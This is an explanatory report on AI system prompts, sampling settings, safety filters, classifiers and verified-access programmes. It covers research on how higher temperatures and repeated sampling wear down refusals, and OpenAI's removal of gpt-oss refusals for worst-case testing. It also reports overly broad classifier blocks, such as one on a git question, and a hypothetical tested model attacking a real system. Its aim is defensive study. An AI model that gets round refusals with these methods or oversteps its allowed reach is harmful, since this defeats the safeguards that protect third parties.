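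xAI's repository was fairly broad at that point. It covered Grok on the web and the bot on X, and it even included text that xAI added to requests sent through its API. But the company seems to have let it lapse. In late October 2025 the GitHub page of xAI listed the latest update as 2 September. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a directory of software projects, dates from around May 2026. It gives the last change as six months earlier and rates the maintainers as inactive. xAI might have left every prompt alone for half a year, but that is hard to believe of a company that had revised them repeatedly in a single month. More likely the public copy no longer matches what Grok receives.

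Anthropic has published the system prompts for claude.ai and its mobile apps since August 2024 and logs the changes, but it does not do this for the API. In April 2026 Willison called it the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. He converted Anthropic's page into a series of dated files to see exactly what had changed between two versions of Claude Opus. In August 2026 he was still finding new material on the page, including a passage on how Claude should discuss the export controls that had briefly taken two of Anthropic's models offline.

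Companies have been more open with coding agents, which are programs that let a model write and run code on the user's computer. The instructions for OpenAI's Codex are public and include a line telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins without good reason. In July 2026 xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, published the source code of its own agent in *grok-build*.

That release followed a privacy scandal, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026). A researcher had found the agent uploading users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. The company stopped the uploads with a setting on its servers, then published the agent's code and prompts. Anyone can now read these prompts, including some that instruct the agent's helper models never to reveal their instructions. The published code still contains the upload feature, which is disabled. Huxiu reports that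 the company could in theory turn it back on without updating the program on users' computers.

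## Temperature and other sampling settings

Changing the sampling settings, which control how software picks each token, can turn a refusal into an answer even though the model and its instructions stay the same.

### From scores to probabilities

A model computes a score for every token it might write next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If token i has the score s(i) and the temperature is T, then:

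- probability of token i = exp(s(i) ÷ T), divided by the sum of exp(s(j) ÷ T) over all tokens j

A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between the scores, and a temperature below 1 widens them. Suppose a model has only two possible replies, a refusal and an answer, and the refusal leads by 3 units. The formula then reduces to 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−3 ÷ T)), which gives a 95% chance of refusal at temperature 1 and 82% at temperature 2. The chance of an answer has almost quadrupled. Other leads give these chances of refusal:

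| Refusal's lead over answering | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 3 units | 99.8% | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| 1 unit | 88.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 3 units behind | 0.2% | 4.7% | 18.2% |

In the last row, the model is more likely to answer than to refuse, and a higher temperature makes it refuse more often. Raising the temperature moves both probabilities towards 50%, which weakens whichever tendency the model has. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding. The model would then always refuse in the first three rows and never refuse in the last.

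The example leaves out that a real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, chooses again after each one, and can refuse in many different words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) looked at how Qwen2.5 7B replied at temperature 2 to requests it refuses under greedy decoding. Within four tokens, 43% of the replies had departed from the greedy opening. Yet about 93% of replies to the same set of requests were still refusals, many worded differently.

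The example also ignores truncation, which discards unlikely tokens before the software picks one. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities total at least p. With a top-p of 0.9, the model in the example would always refuse at temperature 1, because refusal alone has a probability of 95% and the software would discard the answer. At temperature 2, refusal has a probability of only 82%, so the software would keep both options. This assumes that the software applies the temperature first. Google Cloud has described temperature as the last step, and in that order the software would discard the answer at either temperature. Two hosts could therefore run the same weights with the same settings and get different refusal rates.

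### Refusals at higher temperatures

People raise the temperature to get variety, for instance in fiction or when they want several different attempts at a problem. NYU's *Effect of Temperature* gives the example of asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to finish a sentence about the sky on a sunny day. At a low temperature the answer is probably always "blue", while at 2 it might be "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today". (The example also told the model that it was not a helpful assistant, which may have contributed.)

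Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing the decoding settings was enough to weaken refusals in open models of the time. High temperatures tended to produce gibberish then, which limited their use. Newer truncation methods keep the text coherent, so more people can use high temperatures, which makes their effect on refusals more important.

Howard and colleagues measured that effect in seven open-weight models: three versions of Qwen, three of Gemma 4, and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 2,650 requests from three public datasets, about half of which a model should refuse. They first recorded which requests each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to every request at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. Three other models voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

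At temperature 2, the models kept an average of 91.9% of their refusals from greedy decoding. The figure ranged from 97.9% for Gemma 4 12B on one dataset to 84.0% for Qwen3.8 27B on another. Qwen3.8 27B was the largest model in the experiment, so being larger did not obviously help a model keep its refusals.

Some of the missing 8.1% is harmless. It includes replies that had degenerated into nonsense, and some of the greedy refusals were over-refusals to begin with. The measure also covers only requests that the model refused under greedy decoding, so it records refusals lost but not refusals gained. Results for Llama 3.1 suggest how much these limitations matter. Between temperatures 1 and 2, the share of greedy refusals that the model kept fell by 6 to 8 points, depending on the dataset, while the share of all requests it handled correctly, refusing what it should and answering the rest,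 fell by only 1 to 4 points.

Higher temperatures rarely turned a harmless answer into a harmful one. When a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, at most 1.4% of its replies at temperature 2 were harmful.

### Ten replies to one request

A figure such as 91.9% describes a single reply. Someone who asks ten times needs only one answer, and the rate per reply does not determine how likely they are to get it. Suppose that, across a set of 100 requests, a model fails to refuse 8% of the time overall. If every request has an 8% chance of being answered on each try, about 57 of them will be answered at least once in ten tries. If the model instead always answers eight of the requests and never answers the other 92, only those eight will be answered in ten tries, the same number as in one.

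Real models fall between these extremes. Howard and colleagues took the requests that a model refused under greedy decoding, sampled ten replies to each, and counted the requests that got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. The last column shows the results with a safeguard they designed.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
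| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

At temperature 2 the average is about 23%, far above the 8% per reply but well below 57%. Lost refusals are evidently concentrated in a minority of requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. The first column matters at least as much as the third, because 1 is a common default temperature. The figure at temperature 1 was a fifth of the figure at temperature 2 in Llama, and at least 44% of it in every other model.

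Llama was also a special case because nearly all of its output at temperature 2 was nonsense with the truncation settings that Meta ships, so Howard and colleagues gave it a newer truncation method. Its figures show what can happen when someone chooses settings that keep high-temperature text readable. An ordinary user who only raised the temperature would have got mostly gibberish.

### Checking for a refusal before sampling

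Refusal-gated decoding, a safeguard proposed by Howard and colleagues, checks whether the model would refuse at temperature 0 before applying the user's temperature setting. The software has the model start a greedy draft and, after every token, compares it with a list of openings the model uses when it refuses. The draft continues while it could still match one of them, as "I" could still become "I'm sorry". Once it can no longer match any, the software discards it and samples a new reply at the user's chosen temperature. If the draft ends without a mismatch, the user receives it as a refusal.

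A few tokens are usually enough because most refusals begin the same way. Of the 91 greedy refusals that Qwen2.5 gave to harmful requests in one dataset, 87 began with the same four words. The software also reuses its processing of the request. For requests the model then answered, the check added one to three tokens on average and lengthened the median wait by 2.2% to 4.3%. Generating a full greedy reply first would have nearly doubled the wait. A second version predicts the refusal from the model's activations and often skips the draft, which cut the delay to at most 0.5%. For six of the seven models, however, the researchers computed the activations in advance and excluded that step from the timing.

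With the check in place, the models kept 98.3% of their greedy refusals at temperature 2. Most of the remaining losses came from refusals with unusual openings. The check missed a fifth of Qwen2.5's refusals, but the model still refused most of those requests when the software sampled a reply, so it lost only 4.3% overall.

An operator could instead screen requests with a separate classifier and use greedy decoding for the suspicious ones. This preserved a similar share of refusals, but on one dataset it removed the variety in responses to up to 77% of the requests that the model would have answered. Refusal-gated decoding left sampling unchanged for at least 98.1% of such requests. It seems worthwhile for a company that offers high temperatures and is satisfied with what the model refuses under greedy decoding, but someone running the model at home has no reason to install it. The check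 also preserves over-refusals and does not block harmful requests that the model answers at temperature 0.

### Safety tests that run once

Most safety tests send each request once. To test how far a single reply can be trusted, Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model received every request five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed each time. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

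At temperature 1, the share of requests that received more than one label across the five seeds ranged from 12.6% (Gemma 3 12B) to 23.6% (Llama 3.1 8B). At temperature 0 the seed should make no difference, yet the labels still changed for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests. Rounding is probably one cause, because graphics chips do not always add long sums in the same order, and a tiny difference in the result can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks. Qwen2.5 gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of requests at temperature 0. The judge, which Larsen had left at its default temperature of 1, was another cause, since it sometimes gave identical replies different labels.

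A changed label often reflects a shift between "partial" and "refusal" rather than from refusal to harmful help. When Larsen merged those two labels, the share of requests whose outcome varied at all across the 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Many of the unstable requests were also about copyright. In Llama, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that this is because replies were less coherent, but it is also consistent with how the softmax works, since raising the temperature will sometimes produce a refusal to a request that a model usually answers.

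Larsen found that 23.6% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 changed outcome in five tries, while Howard and colleagues found that only 3.2% of refused requests got through in ten tries at the same temperature. Larsen counted changes among three labels, in either direction, on a set rich in borderline requests, and applied no truncation. Howard and colleagues counted only clear refusals that became coherent replies of another kind. Neither number is wrong, but a reader who saw either number without its definition could easily misjudge the model.

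For Llama, a single reply at temperature 0 matched the majority of five replies 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1 the match rate fell to 90.3%, and taking the majority of three replies raised it only to 94.8%. These figures are slightly too high, because the replies being checked were among the five. So a test that sends each request once at temperature 1 gives an unreliable verdict on roughly one request in ten.

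Random variation between runs has less effect on an overall harmful compliance rate, because errors in the two directions partly cancel across hundreds of requests. It matters much more when a developer wants to know whether a particular dangerous request is safely refused, or whether a small change in the score is meaningful. A test at temperature 0 is the most repeatable, but it can't show how often a product running at temperature 1 will comply with harmful requests, and no single run can show what happens when a user keeps trying.

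### Providers withdraw the controls

Customers of the largest AI companies can no longer adjust these settings on many current models. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, including Opus 5, Anthropic returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. In its migration guide, Anthropic recommends using prompts instead and warns developers who relied on temperature 0 that this setting never guaranteed identical outputs.

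OpenAI restricts the use of temperature and top-p when a model writes out reasoning before it replies. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove both settings from their requests unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers cannot set temperature or top-p on those two models.

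Google first discouraged developers from changing the sampling settings, then disabled the settings in newer models. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1, citing how the company had optimised the model's reasoning. In July 2026 Google announced that Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all later models would ignore the three settings, and that future generations would return an error if developers set them. That should cover Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in October. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests controlling consistency through the reasoning level and a fixed output format.

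The companies explain the change in these guides only in terms of how well the models work, though they may also have wanted to protect refusals. The change stops customers from raising the temperature to wear down refusals, but anyone can still resend a request at the default temperature, which got past some refusals in all seven models that Howard and colleagues tested. Customers also can't lower the temperature to get more consistent output, so operators of these models can't follow Larsen's recommendation to use low temperatures where safety is critical.

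It is also unclear how much the published measurements apply to the strongest hosted models, which now reason before nearly every reply. Howard and colleagues ran all seven models without reasoning. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that customers can no longer switch reasoning off, which most settings on Opus 5 allowed, and can only choose how much effort the model puts into it. The effect of reasoning on refusals would have to be measured. It might make them more stable, because the model can consider a request before it commits to an opening word, or less stable, because there are more tokens on which chance can act.

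When a model reasons, OpenAI's guide also has developers remove the option that returns token probabilities. Outside testers could use those probabilities to estimate from one reply how close the model came to opening differently. Without them, testers have to send the request many times and count how often each opening appears.

### Undoing and tracing a setting

A sampling setting such as temperature is the easiest of these changes to undo because it applies to one request and leaves the weights unchanged. In practice, an operator's software usually sends the same setting every time, so a bad choice lasts until somebody edits the code. Open-weight models often come with a file of recommended sampling settings, and copies of the model include any changes made to that file. Hashing all the files in a download, as Fafuła did, would reveal such a change.

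A reply does not show which settings were sent with the request. Only someone who logs the requests, usually the provider or the operator, can look the settings up afterwards, and there may be no log if the model runs on a private computer. Google began storing requests by default on 26 October 2026 for new paid projects that use its older Gemini interface, but customers can opt out and existing projects keep their previous logging setting. The user of a company's chatbot sees neither the settings nor the log. An outsider could send the same request many times and notice that the replies vary unusually widely, but a different checkpoint or a hidden prompt might have the same effect.

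Even the person who chose a setting can be wrong about whether it applies. Claude Opus 5 returns an error when a tester requests temperature 0, so the tester knows that the test did not run as planned. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the same request but replies at whatever temperature Google uses, and the tester may report results for a setting that never applied. On 8 October 2026, Google also began automatically sending requests for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. An operator who had chosen a low temperature for the older model presumably lost that setting that day without changing any code.

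## Safety filters and permissions that customers can change

The providers that withdrew temperature settings still let customers change some safeguards. Within written limits, operators can use the system prompt to loosen or tighten a model's behaviour. Google and Microsoft also let customers adjust separate filters. OpenAI and Anthropic relax their cybersecurity safeguards for customers whose identity and work they have checked.

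### Written limits on operators

xAI could put whatever it liked in Grok's system prompt because it owned the model. Operators have to stay within their provider's rules. OpenAI (2025) publishes its rules in the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. Every instruction has a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it |
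|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Nobody, in any conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or a system message | OpenAI |
| Developer | The operator, or OpenAI's defaults | OpenAI; the operator can change the defaults |
| User | The person chatting, or OpenAI's defaults | OpenAI and the operator; users can change the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, for example on style | Operators and users, even by implication |

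OpenAI uses the term "system message" only for text that it adds itself, so a system prompt written by an operator has only developer authority. Root rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or causing direct physical harm. Below that level, OpenAI gives operators broad latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. Only an explicit instruction can override some defaults, including truthfulness, but an implicit one is enough for others. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for swearing.

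Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that under the February 2025 version of the spec, whoever held the top level of authority could change all the other rules. OpenAI's system messages then had the same authority as its fixed rules. In September 2025, OpenAI placed the root level above system messages, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A revision of 18 August 2026 mostly concerned teenagers and questions with false premises, and OpenAI's summary mentions no change to the levels.

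Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. Operators can restrict what Claude does, change its defaults and give users more freedom, though never more than the operators have themselves. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business might plausibly have a reason for it, but give less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows. A few hard constraints, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, apply whatever anyone says. Operators also can't make Claude work against its users. Claude should always tell people what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

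Suppose a hospital builds an assistant for its intensive-care nurses. In the system prompt, the hospital explains who the users are, asks for plain answers about maximum drug doses and forbids discussion of patients' bills. Under the Model Spec, the model should follow these instructions. A nurse can ask for shorter answers but can't lift the ban on discussing bills, because the hospital's instructions take priority over the nurse's. If a user announces a plan to poison a patient, the root rule against physical harm overrides the hospital's request for plain answers.

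Claude should reach much the same results by weighing the evidence. The constitution discusses a nearly identical case, in which Claude can answer questions about maximum doses more freely when it has good reason to think the user is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pretend to be doctors. The hospital's description of its staff is better evidence than a stranger's claim in a chat. Claude should also examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be careful.

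Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules might diverge if a hospital told its assistant never to mention emergency services. Anthropic wants Claude to ignore that instruction when someone's life is in danger. OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information in ChatGPT but only encourages operators to offer the same. Its root rules might well lead to the same answer, though.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully match the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation. A system prompt also instructs only the model, so if a separate classifier screens the hospital's requests, the nurses may get refusals that the hospital can't remove by changing its prompt.

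### Filters on Gemini and Azure

Google and Microsoft let customers adjust some of those separate filters. The table is based on the companies' developer documentation as of late 2025, and the defaults for newer models may differ.

| | Google's Gemini API | Microsoft's Azure service |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable categories | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm |
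| What the threshold measures | How likely the content is to be harmful | How severe the content is |
| Default | Off for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 | Blocks medium and high severity |
| Available without approval | Any threshold, including off | Stricter blocking, or blocking of high severity only |
| Needs approval | None of the adjustable settings | Turning a filter off, or labelling content without blocking it |

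Filters based on likelihood and filters based on severity can give opposite results. A strict likelihood filter blocks a mild insult because it is almost certainly an insult, while a severity filter may let it through. An ambiguous remark that would be a grave threat if the speaker meant it could pass the likelihood filter but not the severity filter. An operator who moves between services that use different measures therefore can't simply copy the settings.

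Google blocks certain core harms, such as content that endangers children, at every setting, and warns that it may review applications with loose settings. On Azure, customers need Microsoft's approval to stop the service from blocking the most severe content in the four categories. Turning off a filter on either service leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so the effect on compliance with harmful requests depends on the underlying model. These refusals also make Google's default less alarming than it looks, though a company making an app for children could easily assume that a filter was running when it wasn't.

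Customers can immediately reverse changes to safety filters and permissions. On Gemini, they set the filter thresholds in each request, as they do with temperature, so there is a record only if someone logs the requests. On Azure, they create a named filter configuration and attach it to a deployed model, and an administrator can look up the configuration later. People using the finished product can't see the filter settings on either platform.

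### Labelled refusals on Claude Opus 5.5

When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Claude Opus 5.5, the customer learns which policy area it fell under and can choose what happens next, but has no threshold to set. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. An attached document can therefore trigger a block even if the question about it is innocent.

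The cybersecurity classifier flags work such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Customers can still use Opus 5.5 to scan source code for vulnerabilities and fix them. Anthropic added a stricter biology classifier because Opus 5.5 is more capable in that field than Opus 5. This classifier flags dual-use questions, which could serve either research or harm, in areas such as virology and toxicology. Questions about symptoms or lab results should pass.

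| Label | What it covers | Model that takes over from Opus 5.5 | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Exploits, malware, attack tools | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology | Dual-use laboratory and molecular work | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Frontier model development | Some work on building competing AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Reasoning extraction | Attempts to copy the model's internal reasoning | None | Yes |

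A fifth label covers other breaches of the usage policy. Anthropic's own apps automatically send a blocked request to the weaker model and notify the user. The conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. Users can turn this off, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. Operators using the API get only the refusal unless they have set up a fallback. The fallback model has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

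An operator can use the labels to decide whether to change its own product, accept a weaker model or complain to Anthropic. If most of the hospital's refusals carry the biology label, its nurses are probably asking about toxicology, and the hospital could decide whether Opus 5 answers them well enough. If the refusals carry the reasoning label, the hospital's own instructions are the more likely cause. Anthropic says this label usually appears when a prompt or tool description includes an instruction to write the model's reasoning into the reply. The hospital can fix this by rewording the instruction, perhaps to request a short explanation instead.

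Anthropic charges for early refusals in three categories to make large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards more expensive. It chose categories in which it had measured few false alarms as of September 2026. It does not charge for cybersecurity refusals, which suggests that their false alarm rate is higher. An operator who sees a sudden rise in cybersecurity refusals should probably suspect false alarms sooner than with a rise in biology refusals.

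Counting labels still misses some cases. After a fallback, Anthropic can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. No model declines those requests, so they carry no refusal label, and an operator has to check which model answered. Some refusals never get a category. A model can also decline in the ordinary text of its reply, and Anthropic distinguishes a refusal by the model itself from a classifier's block. To measure over-refusal, the hospital would still need to read a sample of replies and run its own test requests.

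### Verified access for security professionals

The work that cybersecurity classifiers block is often routine for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that relax these safeguards for vetted applicants. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red, which the company's *Changelog* dates to 7 August 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

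| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, vulnerability research |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
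| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, such as power grids |

Anthropic changes the safeguards and leaves the choice of model to the customer. The same Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2 accepts more security work in a higher tier. Every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards stay as they were. (Anthropic's help page on fallbacks describes Opus 5.5 as outside the programme, which contradicts the programme's own page, updated on 6 October.)

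OpenAI varies its safeguards through both a setting and separate models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol, but a customer needs Red to reduce them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Organisations with Red can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, and may apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables access, and on the newer models somebody must then turn Daybreak on for the request. Two employees of one company could therefore send the same question to GPT-6 Sol and get different answers because only one had turned Daybreak on.

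Both companies vet applicants. Individuals need a paid account and must pass an identity check, and OpenAI also requires a physical security key to sign in. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a testing firm for evidence such as public credit for finding a vulnerability or a recognised accreditation. Anthropic reviews every Specialized applicant together with the US government. An earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* also listed reasons for rejecting an organisation, including the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, or that its customers were mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement.

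Approved organisations can't automatically pass the looser safeguards on to their own customers. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal work and directs companies that want to serve outsiders to a partner programme. Anthropic approves each outside service separately and currently rejects any product that lets customers prompt the model themselves. It normally requires participants to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse.

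The companies can remove access without changing the model. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI may revoke an individual's approval if that person turns off the required account security or no longer has a qualifying key. Restoring the key does not restore access, and the person must go through verification again and may not be approved. OpenAI has also withdrawn Daybreak Blue from accounts affected by a fault in its own verification process and asked their owners to reapply.

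### What a test report has to record

A model can refuse more or less often depending on the account, the tier and a setting in the request, so readers need to know more than the model's name to interpret a test. For example, when SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, it rarely refused requests about evading biological screening when the classifiers were off, but always refused them when the full safeguards were on.

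A model's access to outside systems also matters. If a tester runs Claude Mythos 5.2 with its cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access on, the model could attack a computer system unrelated to the test.

The safeguard setting and internet access would both affect what this imaginary result means. With the safeguards off, the test would show what the model was inclined to do without a classifier intervening. It couldn't show how often customers of Fable 5.2 would encounter the same behaviour, because a classifier might block the work or pass it to Opus 4.8. Somebody who read only that Claude had attacked a real system could therefore overestimate the danger of the public product, while testing only Fable 5.2 could miss a serious fault in the underlying model. Internet access would determine who could get hurt, because the same behaviour in a sealed test environment would affect nobody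 outside it.

A useful test report therefore lists the exact model, the classifiers that were running, the account's access tier, the contents of the system prompt, the tools and networks the model could reach, and any fallback to a weaker model. Testing software can make part of this easy. For example, Inspect, a program from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lets testers name the fallback models in advance, and its results include the policy area of a classifier's refusal when there is one.

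### Broad blocks and broad exemptions

Critics of broad blocking can cite Anthropic's own *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which calls the safeguards' blocks "intentionally broad", tells people doing cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates, and advises professional biologists against using Fable at all for now. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes a block on a question about new configuration options in git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. This is one person's complaint, but it shows that a classifier can block requests far from those it is meant to catch.

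Critics' best argument is that the restrictions burden defenders who obey the rules, since they must wait for approval or work with a weaker model, while a criminal can download an open-weight model and edit out its refusals. Verification doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and in October demand was pushing Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access past their two-week target. A talented beginner with no certificates, employer or published work is also much harder to verify than an established firm.

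AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, defends blocking combined with verification. It describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later, and concludes that the block was right because Anthropic could not yet know who was asking. It adds that the early successful applicants seemed to have public work tied to a specific organisation, which somewhat supports the critics' point about beginners. Falling back to an older model makes blocking less harmful to defenders without approval, who still get some help.

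One argument against broad exemptions is that an identity check establishes only who opened an account, which an employee can later misuse or a thief can steal. Exempting more people creates more of these accounts, each with access to abilities that the provider considered too dangerous for general release. The requirements for security keys, data retention and limited numbers of users address this risk, but critics can fairly ask whether they would still work if hundreds of thousands of people qualified.

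Vetting also can't stop a model from doing harm while working for an honest user. OpenAI's Model Spec lists the risk that an assistant misunderstands its task or follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. If that happened during a security test of real systems, an exempt model would have fewer safeguards to stop it. This is a good reason to limit what an exempt model can reach as well as who can use it. It is a much weaker reason to stop a verified defender from using one to analyse malware on an isolated machine, where the model's mistakes would probably stay contained.

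## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing its weights

OpenAI can withdraw a security tester's looser safeguards because the model runs on OpenAI's servers. It gave up that control over gpt-oss in August 2025, when it published the model's weights. A developer that can't patch or monitor other people's copies has a practical reason to finish its safety work before release and to consider how others could modify the model.

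Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its researchers modified the model as a determined attacker might and measured what the modified copies could do. Earlier developers had mostly tested their models as released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, cites the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. Those reports estimated possible harm from how often the models refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would start by removing those refusals.

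### The modified copies and their results

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They applied OpenAI's own training methods to a near-final checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model. One copy, changed only to remove its refusals, answered nearly every unsafe request and kept about the same general abilities. Other copies also had extra training in biology or hacking. OpenAI kept the copies private, and the paper describes their training only in outline.

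The researchers checked whether the copies reached OpenAI's own danger threshold, called High, and compared them with existing models. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without the model. The comparison covered three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. OpenAI relied on this comparison more than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights.

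| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Fixing failed experiments | Worse | Clearly better than the others |
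| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

The last column probably exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, though an attacker could.

SecureBio, which later found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, ran the outside biology tests. Its results were less reassuring than OpenAI's own because the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3. OpenAI had treated a stronger product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only a month before, so the modified gpt-oss may not have been far below that threshold. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after it finished its analysis. METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models, gave feedback on the study.

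Extra training in hacking made little difference. The modified copy did slightly better on professional challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Removing refusals did not help either, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

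An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching a program's code for flaws on a private computer might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. The study contributed to its decision to release the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have underestimated the worst case, because their training data were limited and their tools simple. Their hacking data, for instance, included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

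### Added risk and total risk

Comparing a new model with those already available measures the risk that its release adds. If a criminal can already download something just as dangerous, withholding gpt-oss protects nobody. This argument is good for a single release but works badly as a rule for many.

Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that scores at most three points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability. If the best open-weight model scores 40 today, ten releases could raise that to 70 without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider the total risk. A fixed threshold such as High does not change when a competitor publishes a model, although the company that set it can still change it.

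One large advance also makes later releases look safer by comparison. In the summer of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an exploit for a known flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. In September, CAISI gave a score of 61.1% to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A new model scoring 60% would have been a big advance in July, but by October its developer could have said that it added nothing.

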